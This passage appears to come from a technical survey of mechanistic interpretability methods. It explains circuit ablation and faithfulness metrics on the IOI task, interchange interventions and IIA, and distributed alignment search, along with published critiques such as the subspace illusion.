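The evidence for these roles is uneven. It is strong for the Name Movers, which gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. Wang and colleagues also computed from the weights what each head would output if it attended fully to a name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for the Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers say they skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction heads for lack of time. They also never ablated the MLP blocks when testing the circuit, although removing every MLP after the first layer left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes what the attention heads contribute when the MLPs are left intact.

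### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads had taken over, and the Negative Name Movers opposed the right answer less. The researchers labelled the eight strongest replacement heads Backup Name Movers, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resembled Name Movers before the ablation. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this.

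The indirect effect is misleading here because the Name Movers do most of the copying in an ordinary run, yet removing them barely changes the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an indirect effect of 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the Name Movers. To correct for this, they hold some later components at their ordinary values during the ablation, so that those components cannot compensate. Since researchers rarely know which components to hold, the method averages over many random choices. With this method, the Name Movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

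Trying every set of heads is impractical in a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also trained a search procedure, JuntaLearner. It ablates heads in sets, first large and then smaller, and learns which heads belong to the sets whose removal does the most damage. They tested it on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the circuits it found did more damage than removing those found by faster, gradient-based methods, even after they subtracted the damage to the other four tasks. The subtraction is useful because a head that supports many behaviours can look essential to any one of them.

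### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and compare the result with the full model. Write F(M) for the full model's average score on the task and F(C) for the circuit's. Then

faithfulness = F(C) / F(M) × 100%

For the IOI circuit, the full model's score F(M) is 3.56 and the circuit's score F(C) is 3.10, so faithfulness is 87%. Some researchers, including Vaidyanathan and colleagues, first subtract from both scores the score that remains when they ablate every candidate component. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 1, the simple ratio is 75% but the adjusted one is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 67%.

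Faithfulness is not enough, because a model may have backup components. If a model has two identical sub-circuits, either of which can produce the answer, an explanation that mentions only one would be perfectly faithful but would omit half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria besides faithfulness.

A circuit C is complete if it still matches the full model M when researchers remove the same components from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the difference |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. In the example, the explanation contains only one sub-circuit, so removing it leaves the explanation empty, while the model still answers correctly.

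A circuit is minimal if every component in it contributes to the behaviour. For each component v, there should be some set K of other components such that removing v after K noticeably changes the score. K is needed because removing a backup head has no visible effect unless the heads it backs up are already missing.

The IOI circuit did reasonably well on minimality. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's score, though some changed it by little more than that. The circuit did worse on completeness. The differences were small when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, but when they searched one head at a time for the most damaging subset, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's score. Those subsets mixed heads from several groups in ways the researchers could not interpret.

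A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads scored within 0.1 of the full model, while the preferred circuit had a gap of 0.46. Choosing by faithfulness alone would have meant picking the simpler circuit, but it did much worse on completeness when random subsets or whole groups of heads were removed.

### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests with three strict requirements:

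- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher than the other.
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the score of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit matters more than removing a connection from a random path added to it.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, and both passed every test. The other four came from trained models. The circuit for continuing a repeated sequence passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test. The IOI circuit and the Greater-Than circuit, which Hanna and his co-authors identified as the circuit for completing years, passed none.

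A circuit can fail the equivalence test while performing almost as well as the full model, because the test counts how often each one scores higher and ignores the margin. A circuit that always scored 1% below the full model would fail. The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with the earlier result that every IOI head has some effect, since a head can have its effect through only some of its connections.

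Both circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are not arbitrary selections. However, this test is easier to pass than it seems, because a random circuit that omits a tenth of the connections will almost always omit some important ones.

When the tests of necessity used resampling, ablating the whole network did less damage on these two tasks than ablating the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

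### How much the score depends on the ablation

The 87% for the IOI circuit also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. They replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages and treated a head as part of the circuit only at particular token positions. Miller and colleagues list six such choices, including the replacement value, the positions, and whether to ablate components or the connections between them. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all the same choices.

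They then varied the ablation method when testing the IOI circuit. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the circuit's score substantially, while resampling instead of averaging lowered it, as did ablating at every position. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at specific positions, so the closest test of their hypothesis ablates all the connections outside that set and nothing else. In that test the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

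The faithfulness score also depends on whether we average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so faithfulness is 100%. But if we compute a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy in the IOI results. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The IOI circuit matches the model on average partly because it overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others.

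Some of this variation is legitimate because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a small transformer compiled from a program that computes what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. The circuit doesn't need this connection if the test is resampling, which changes nothing, but does need it if the test is zeroing, which destroys the position information. Similarly, a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all should use zeros, while one who wants only the parts that choose between names should use averages. A faithfulness score is therefore close to meaningless without a description of the ablation.

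### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers might accept that a faithfulness score is arbitrary and still use it to decide which of two circuits is better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can be used this way in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. Their main faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's on one set of 100 prompts. They compared this score with the circuit's behaviour on 100 other prompts, measured as the share of answers on which it agrees with the model. For Greater-Than, they instead counted answers later than the starting year. They always measured behaviour with resampling, whichever ablation they used for faithfulness. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with worse behaviour had the higher faithfulness score.

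The researchers compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit has an obvious advantage. They began with published circuits for four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, and ten circuits from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known mechanisms. They made alternative circuits by replacing part of each one, from a single component to three-quarters of the circuit, with components from outside it. They used no search algorithm, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation.

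With resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits in the four language-model tasks. Other ablations were usually worse:

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

For Greater-Than, choosing by the zero-ablation score was no better than chance, and in misranked pairs the favoured circuit's behaviour was 25.5 percentage points worse on average. Because behaviour was always measured with resampling, the last two columns partly show that different ablations rank circuits differently, much as Miller and colleagues had found. This doesn't affect the resampling column.

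Geng and colleagues next compared circuits from four automated search methods. ACDC tests connections by patching them, EAP and EAP-IG estimate their effects from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which ones to keep. On the four language-model tasks, again with resampling, the behaviourally worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. This happened at similar overall rates with scores based on logits or the probability of the right answer.

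The losses in these pairs were small, however, averaging 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points depending on the method. With 100 test prompts and three donors for each, one point is three answers out of 300, so chance probably accounts for some of the misrankings. The finding matters most at the end of a search, when a researcher is choosing between good candidates. It is weaker evidence that researchers relying on faithfulness would mistake bad circuits for good ones, at least with resampling.

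### Activations the network never normally has

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit keep computing during the test, but some of their inputs have been replaced. In the earlier example, an activation was always 4 or 6. Suppose that in ordinary runs the 6 occurs only when a second activation is high. Resampling can supply a 6 while the second activation is low, a combination that no real input produces. A component that receives both may respond in a way it never does in normal use. One circuit can score above another because its components happen to be less affected by such combinations.

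To test this, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. Each pair differed by at least half a percentage point in behaviour and was misranked on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the connections outside them to the values those connections have when the intact model processes the same prompt. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections per pair, and counted a success only if a single selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

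Geng and colleagues reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that had used resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically the inputs to a single component. This is good evidence that the replacement values influence which circuit scores higher. It is less clear that they explain the errors in particular, because with 50 attempts some rankings would reverse by luck. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoration makes a right ranking wrong. Geng and colleagues warn that restored values may give a circuit information it could not have computed itself, so they offer restoration as a way to diagnose errors, not as a better score.

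### Which parts matter, and what they compute

A circuit that passes these tests contains components that matter for the behaviour, on the inputs and with the replacement values the researcher chose. The tests don't establish what each component does. For example, ablating the S-Inhibition heads lowers the IOI score. We would expect this whether the heads reduce the Name Movers' attention to the name "John" or to a position in the sentence, whatever name is there.

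Wang and colleagues separated these possibilities by choosing donors that changed one kind of information at a time. When the donor had different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the donor repeated the same name but swapped the two names in the first clause, the difference fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Changing both gave −3.16. The heads therefore carry both kinds of information, and position has more influence than the name. Averaging the heads' outputs would have removed both at once and shown only that the score fell.

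## Swapping an intermediate result from one input to another

Donor inputs that differed from the base input in one respect showed what the S-Inhibition heads contribute, which ablation alone could not do. An interchange intervention applies the same idea to a named variable in a high-level algorithm. The researcher copies the activations said to hold that variable from the donor run into the base run, and makes the matching change in the algorithm. The algorithm then predicts a particular answer, which is a stricter test than predicting that the score will drop.

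### One swap, step by step

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum, `s`, and then adds the third. The base input is (1, 3, 5) and the donor is (4, 5, 6).

1. Run the algorithm on the donor and record `s`, which is 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base with `s` set to 9. The result, 9 + 5 = 14, is the prediction.
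3. Run the network on the donor and record the activations that the mapping assigns to `s`.
4. Run the network on the base, replace those activations with the recorded ones, and let everything after them recompute.
5. Check whether the network outputs 14.

Without the swap, the answers are 9 for the base and 15 for the donor, so 14 matches neither. If the network still output 9, it would seem not to use these activations. If it output 15, the activations would seem to hold the donor's whole sum.

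Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced the measure. For one variable V, it is

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[H(b; V = V(d)) = L(b; A = A(d))]

The sum runs over n pairs of a base input b and a donor d. H is the algorithm's answer, L is the network's answer, and A is the set of activations assigned to V. V(d) and A(d) are the values of V and A when the input is d, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Ideally the sum covers every pair of inputs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so researchers usually sample pairs.

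### Two donors for the equality network

In this example from the hierarchical equality task, the base is (3, 3, 5, 8). The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so `left` is true, `right` is false and the answer is false. According to the two-stage explanation, a certain site holds `left`. The table compares this explanation with the three earlier rivals, using two new donors.

| The site holds | Answer with donor (1, 1, 4, 4) | Answer with donor (1, 2, 4, 4) |
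|---|---|---|
| `left` | false | true |
| only a | true | true |
| the answer | true | false |
| nothing the network uses | false | false |

With the first donor, `left` stays true, so the two-stage explanation predicts no change. With the second, `left` becomes false, so neither pair matches and the answer changes to true.

No two rows of the table are the same, but each column leaves the four explanations in two tied pairs. A swap has only two possible answers, so it can divide the explanations into at most two groups. The donor (3, 1, 4, 4) instead separates `left`, which predicts true, from its three rivals, which all predict false. A result of true would count against all three rivals, but a result of false would not show which of them is right.

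No donor can distinguish `left` from one further rival, in which the site holds both a and b and the network compares them later. A donor that supplies both items also supplies the relation between them, so the two hypotheses always predict the same result. To separate them, the researcher has to split the site's activations and swap the parts separately. This kind of test showed that the BERT site described earlier held two words instead of their relation.

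### One level at a time, then several together

Each variable in a hierarchy needs its own test. When Geiger and colleagues test one variable, they remove all the other intermediate variables from the algorithm, so that a failure at `right`, for example, doesn't count against `left`. Averaging the resulting scores can hide a stage that failed completely. If the answers are true or false and equally common, a site unrelated to its variable will score about 50%. If an explanation's four variables score 100%, 100%, 100% and 50%, the average is 87.5%, even though there is no evidence for the fourth.

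The score for a single variable can mislead in the same way. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that computes logical AND from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with two neurons:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1, which happens only for (1, 1). The explanation is that h₁ holds x₁ and h₂ holds x₂. The four inputs give 16 pairs of base and donor for each variable, or 32 swaps in all. The network's output matches the prediction in 26 of them, so the IIA is 81.25%.

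This score is less impressive than it looks, because the algorithm predicts "false" for 24 of the 32 swaps, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. Of the eight swaps that should give "true", the network passes only the two in which the base and the donor are both (1, 1), so that the swap changes nothing. It fails the other six. For example, with base (0, 1) and donor (1, 0), h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.50. According to the explanation, both inputs now count as 1, but h₁ + h₂ is only 0.95. A separate IIA for each predicted answer would have shown the problem. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network on one of the failed swaps, and a single update raised its IIA to 100% without changing its answer to any of the four ordinary inputs.

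Beckers and co-authors proposed taking the largest discrepancy over all interventions instead of the average, an alternative that Geiger and colleagues mention in their 2025 paper on the theory of causal abstraction. If each swap either passes or fails, a single failure would be enough to reject the explanation, which is too strict for most trained networks. Reporting the lowest score among the variables is a reasonable compromise.

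Variables that pass when swapped one at a time can still fail when swapped together, so the next step is to swap several at once, each from its own donor. For the earlier base (3, 3, 5, 8), setting `left` to false with the donor (1, 2, 4, 4) should change the answer to true. Setting `right` to true with the donor (6, 6, 7, 7) should also change it to true, because both pairs then match. With both changes, exactly one pair matches, so the answer should be false. A network that answered "true" whenever either site received a new value would pass both single swaps but fail the joint one.

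None of these tests shows that a later variable takes an earlier one as its input. We can test this with what Geiger and colleagues call a recursive interchange intervention. We swap the earlier variable, record the later variable's resulting activations, and put only those into a fresh run on the base input. If the earlier variable acts through the later one, the output should be the same as after the original swap. The effect should also disappear if we keep the original swap but hold the later variable's activations at their base values.

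### The first tests on language

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed the swap into a method for testing whole algorithms. They credit the swap itself to a 2020 study by Geiger, Richardson and Potts. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

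The dataset's labels came from an algorithm that works up a tree. It determines the relation between each pair of matching words, then between phrases such as "baker" and "angry baker", and finally between the sentences. A fine-tuned BERT model reached 88.5% accuracy on the hardest version of the test, while an LSTM, an older architecture, reached 46.3%. Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether BERT did better because it computes something like this tree.

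The researchers tested one variable of the tree at a time. In a simplified example, the base pair's label is "entailment" and the donor pair's is "contradiction". If BERT stores the relation between the noun phrases at the chosen site and uses it, replacing it with the donor pair's relation should change the output to "neutral". They ran such swaps for 14 variables at many sites in all but the last of BERT's layers. They used 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly, which gives a million ordered pairs for each variable and site.

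This study came before IIA and used a different score. Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest set of examples in which every pair could be swapped in both directions with the predicted result. At least one of those swaps had to change the algorithm's answer, since otherwise a site the network ignores could pass. For almost all variables, the sets they found covered a significant number of the examples in BERT but were much smaller in the LSTM.

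They concluded that BERT partially realises the tree, which seems right, but they chose the sets of examples, and the best site for each variable, by where the swaps worked. The result therefore doesn't show how the network handles other examples. They had also trained both models on labels for the phrases as well as for the full sentences, and without the phrase labels BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5%. The swaps are evidence that, when judging whole sentences, BERT used the intermediate relations the researchers had taught it, but not that a network would discover such relations from the final labels alone.

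The study also compared swaps with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. Probes recovered the relation between the object noun phrases at nearly every site the researchers examined, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. Suppose, for example, that a network has three neurons that compute i + j, i + j + k and k, and its output depends only on the second. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first neuron, but swapping that neuron's activation doesn't change the output.

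### Computing an answer or forwarding it

A successful swap does not always show which part of a network does the computing. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, consider a network with two modules that exchange messages. One module, the source, has records of who holds each object. The other, the receiver, has records of where each person is and answers the question "Where is the football?" The source might send the holder's name, which the receiver then looks up in its own records. He and Wu call this recombination. But if the source also has people's locations, it might compute the answer itself and send it to the receiver, which only forwards it. They call this relay. Ablating the message would ruin the answer in both cases.

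A standard swap doesn't distinguish the two kinds of receiver either. Suppose that in the base input Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The usual donor changes only who holds the football, so Bill has it and is still in the hospital. After the swap, the output is "hospital" whether the receiver forwards the donor's answer or looks up Bill's location in the base input.

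He and Wu solve this by also changing the receiver's facts in the donor. In their donor, Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen. The swap transfers only the source's message, so the receiver keeps the base's records, in which Bill is in the hospital. Each explanation now predicts a different answer.

| What the receiver does with the donor's message | Answer | Where the answer comes from |
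|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | room | Jeff's location in the base |
| Forwards the answer it contains | kitchen | Bill's location in the donor |
| Looks up the person it names | hospital | Bill's location in the base |

One swap is enough here, unlike in the equality task, because more than two answers are possible. He and Wu use only cases in which all three answers differ. They select the cases from the stated facts before looking at any output, so the network's behaviour cannot influence the choice.

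To check that the test is accurate, He and Wu built four small reference networks whose architecture determines where the answer is computed. In two of them, the part that produces the answer sees only the source's message, so the source must have computed the answer. In the other two, the source sends information about the person and the receiver reads its own records. All four answered every question correctly and did much worse with the channel cut. Swapping the message changed every output in all four, so accuracy, ablation and whether the swap had an effect could not distinguish the designs. The three-answer test classified all 4,096 cases correctly, 1,024 for each network.

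The architecture determined the answer in those networks, so a comparison between two models with the same architecture is more informative. He and Wu trained two such models, in which the source could read both sets of records. For one model, they scrambled the receiver's records during training, so that only the source could work out the answer. The two models answered 512 and 510 of 512 questions correctly. A standard swap made both give the donor's answer in all 512 cases. With three-answer donors, the model trained on scrambled records gave the donor's answer every time, and the other gave the recombined answer every time. He and Wu also replaced one module's records at run time. The answers of the model trained on scrambled records followed the source's records, and the other model's answers followed the receiver's, which confirms both conclusions by a separate method.

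Their main experiment used four language models of 6.9 million parameters each, whose modules communicate only through a shared broadcast. The models learned what to send by training only on final answers. After the swap, they gave the recombined answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases (97%) and the donor's answer in 1%. Without any intervention, they gave the recombined answer in 0.4% of cases.

### Following the effect to the next stage

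The 97% figure shows that the receiver combines the message with its own records, but not how. He and Wu's hypothesis was that the message changes the receiver's memory queries, the activations that determine which record it reads. The message could also affect the answer directly, through the receiver's other activations. They separated the two routes with a pair of interventions like those described above for the order of stages:

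- **Restoring the queries:** they kept the donor's message but reset the receiver's final queries to their ordinary values. The original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.
- **Installing the queries:** they kept the base's own message and inserted only the queries that the swap had produced. This reproduced the output of the full swap, also in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

These totals include 33 cases in which the original swap had no effect, so there was no change to undo. Of the other 2,015 cases, both interventions worked in 2,013. Random changes of the same size to the queries left at least 93% of the swap's effect in place, so disturbing the queries is not enough to restore the output. He and Wu also took queries from a second donor, in which a third person, Cara, held the football. In 572 of 586 cases, the receiver then gave Cara's location. This evidence for a two-stage explanation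 is unusually complete because it covers the message, the queries and the link between them.

He and Wu designed the modules, so they knew every route between them, which researchers rarely do. They added a second route and trained two models to work with either one. When they zeroed the broadcast, the models lost only 22 and 6 answers out of 512. Swapping a message still changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined one, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise. The swap detected a use of the broadcast that ablation would have made look almost negligible, although most answers did not change to the recombined one.

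They also tried the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model, using a name that the model generates and later looks up in a table of codes. Swapping the name's activations raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The effect is clear, but in the other 57 cases the swapped activations did not determine the answer.

### How language models track characters' beliefs

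*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of swap to test a multi-stage explanation of how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks characters' beliefs. The model reads stories built from a template, such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

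In their explanation, the model marks each character, object and drink as first or second in the story. They call these marks ordering IDs. The model then answers in two lookups:

1. At each drink's token, it stores the drink's ordering ID together with those of the matching character and object. The question supplies the IDs for "Carla" and "cup", and the model uses them to find the ID of the right drink, which is "second".
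2. It uses that ID to find the word "coffee".

If this is right, the final token before the answer should hold "second" before it holds "coffee". To test this, Prakash and colleagues used a donor story in which Carla and the cup come first and the drinks are new, so that the right answer is "tea". If the final token's activations hold the drink itself, swapping them into the base story should produce "tea". If they hold the ordering ID, the swap transfers "first", and the model should name the first drink in the base story, "beer". If the model doesn't use these activations, the answer should stay "coffee".

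The researchers repeated the swap at every layer, with 80 pairs of stories, and tested the earlier variables in similar ways.

| Variable | Activations swapped | Predicted answer | Layers with the predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDs of the characters and objects | At the character and object tokens, with the drink tokens held fixed | beer | 20–34 |
| IDs stored with each drink | At the drink tokens | beer | 33–38 (strongest) |
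| ID of the right drink | At the final token | beer | 34–52 |
| The drink itself | At the final token | tea | after 56 |

The last swap gave the predicted answer in all 80 cases. The third swap is more revealing because it changed the answer to one that is correct for neither story, which is hard to explain if the model simply carries the word for the drink forward from the story. The layers are also in the expected order, and the second lookup apparently happens between layers 52 and 56.

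The first row shows why swapping one variable can require holding another fixed. Changing the IDs at the character and object tokens should change both the copies stored with the drinks and the copies in the question, so the copies would still match and the answer would stay the same. When the researchers froze the drink tokens, only the copies in the question could change, and the model named the other drink. As the explanation predicts, this effect did not appear without the freezing.

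Each story contains only two drinks, which weakens the test. Three of the four predictions are that the model will switch to the other drink, and a swap that merely reversed its choice would produce the same result. Stories with three drinks would be a stricter test, since the ID would have to pick out one of two alternatives. The experiments also used only questions that the model answered correctly. Although the task is about beliefs, the same two lookups could answer the question of which drink goes with Carla and the cup, so if the explanation holds, the experiments establish a method for retrieving linked items from a text.

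Beliefs matter more when the story states whether one character can see the other. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates a "visibility ID" and uses it to look up information about the character who is seen. They swapped in activations from a story in which the character can see the other, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Swapping the activations of the visibility sentence produced this change in layers 10–23, and swapping those of the question and answer tokens produced it after layer 31. In the layers between, only swapping both together produced it.

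Prakash and colleagues propose that single swaps fail because the lookup needs matching copies of the visibility ID in both places, and a single swap changes only one of them. Someone who tested one site at a time would have concluded that neither held the information in those layers. However, the joint swap replaces the activations for the whole visibility sentence and everything after it. This imports a large part of the donor run, so we would expect the swap to succeed under many other explanations too. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from two-character stories exactly what the lookup retrieves, though their results are consistent with its being the ordering ID of the character who is seen.

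## Searching for where an intermediate result is stored

A narrower swap than the joint one by Prakash and colleagues would transfer only the part of an activation that holds the variable. To do this, the researcher first has to find that part, which need not be a set of neurons.

### Why a variable may be spread across neurons

Training adjusts weights to reduce errors, and nothing in that process favours giving each variable its own neurons. The next layer multiplies activations by a matrix of weights, so it can use a weighted combination of neurons as easily as a single neuron. The AND network described earlier could therefore store its two inputs rotated by 20 degrees and still answer correctly.

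A variable can also be spread across larger components, such as attention heads. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, searched GPT-2 small for the variable that records the position of the repeated name in the IOI task. They found a direction with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8. No single head in that layer scored above 0%, and the two S-Inhibition heads there together scored less than 20%. IIA exaggerates this contrast because it doesn't count effects too small to change an answer, but someone who swapped one head at a time would still have missed the variable.

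### Distributed alignment search

In their 2023 study of the equality network, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns where to swap. For a base input b, a donor d and a chosen site, one swap works like this:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the site's activations, a(b) and a(d).
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R, so that each coordinate becomes a weighted combination of neurons.
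3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base with the donor's.
4. Rotate back, and let the rest of the network recompute.

The activation that goes back into the network is

a′ = R⁻¹[P R a(d) + (I − P) R a(b)]

where P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, and I − P does the opposite. The high-level algorithm supplies the answer the swap should produce, H(b; V = V(d)). Gradient descent then adjusts R to minimise

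loss(R) = −Σ log p(H(b; V = V(d)) | b, a′)

where p is the probability the network gives that answer when it runs on b with a′ at the site. The sum runs over pairs of inputs. Only R changes during training, and the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher still has to choose the site and k. To align several variables at once, each gets its own block of coordinates and its own donor.

DAS found structure on the hierarchical equality task that a search over neurons had missed. In the first layer of a 16-neuron network, the best groups of neighbouring neurons gave the two-stage algorithm an IIA of 0.60. Replacing DAS's learned rotation with the nearest assignment of whole neurons gave 0.73. DAS itself reached 0.88 with one direction for each of the two variables, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. The 0.88 is arguably more impressive than the 1.00, because eight directions per variable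 take up all 16 dimensions and so give DAS the most freedom.

### Optimising the score that serves as evidence

Once the researcher has chosen the site, an ordinary interchange intervention has nothing to tune, but DAS still has to learn a rotation. For the 768-dimensional BERT site discussed earlier, that rotation has 294,528 free parameters. Training sets them to maximise agreement with the algorithm, and the researcher then reports agreement with the algorithm as evidence for it.

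A direction fitted to little data may not show where the network stores an intermediate result. Suppose the base is "The Colosseum is in", the donor is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and training finds a direction that changes "Rome" to "Paris". Wu and colleagues point out that a direction fitted to a single pair of facts agrees with a dummy algorithm that always returns the donor's answer. They expect that many directions would do this but few would work for any other pair. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones. The equality scores above, however, were measured on the training examples.

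Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on equality networks with random weights, whose accuracy was 50%. In small networks, the search could not raise IIA above chance, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They concluded that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That seems right for the small networks, but the results from the large ones suggest that the search can find random structure to exploit when the hidden layer is large enough.

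### The subspace illusion

A learned direction can pass on new inputs and still be one that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

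The next swap is along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the donor. The hidden units start at (1, 0, 1) in the base and (5, 0, 5) in the donor. Along that direction the two runs differ only because of h₁, but the swap spreads the difference equally over h₁ and h₂, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the swap had replaced x, but the swap activates h₂, which no ordinary input does.

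This can happen in a transformer's MLP blocks because many dimensions of their activations are disconnected. The MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but affects the rest of the model only through a matrix that compresses them to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in this MLP that carries name position in the IOI task, and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, as a percentage of the logit difference. The swap is meant to push this above 100%, where the model prefers the wrong name on average.

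| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

If the network uses the direction, removing the disconnected part should make no difference. Removing it made little difference for the residual stream, but eliminated most of the effect for the MLP. Makelov and colleagues also checked the residual-stream result using a direction found without training on outputs. They computed the direction that most shifts the Name Mover heads' attention from one name to the other, and swapping activations along it reduced the logit difference by 111.5%.

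### Is it an illusion?

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a direction the network really uses may include some of that variation. They see such cases as facts about how the network represents things, which a good method ought to discover.

They also argue that Makelov and colleagues' test would reject h₃, the unit that carries the signal. The connected part of h₃'s direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation a swap along it moves the output from 1 only to 1.8. But they use this vector as it is, with a length below 1, while Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a vector of length 1. At that length the output becomes 5, so h₃ passes. The misleading direction also passes, because its connected part points the same way. The toy network is too small to show whether the test works. Makelov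 and colleagues concede that the labels are artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer can make the misleading direction play the role of h₃. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

The other disagreement is about the 46.7%. Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of 4% as a failure to find anything, and note that the logit measure can be large when behaviour barely changes. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure is about 50% even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that reliably removes half the preference matters even if it never changes an answer alone.

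The −8% is the most informative result. Swapping the whole MLP activation transfers the learned direction along with everything that normally accompanies it, yet the preference for the right name did not fall at all. Whatever one calls the direction, this is good evidence that GPT-2 does not normally pass name position through that MLP. The MLP could instead hold the variable in two places whose effects cancel, but Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because they expect similar directions in every MLP between two communicating components.

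### Mappings that do the algorithm's work

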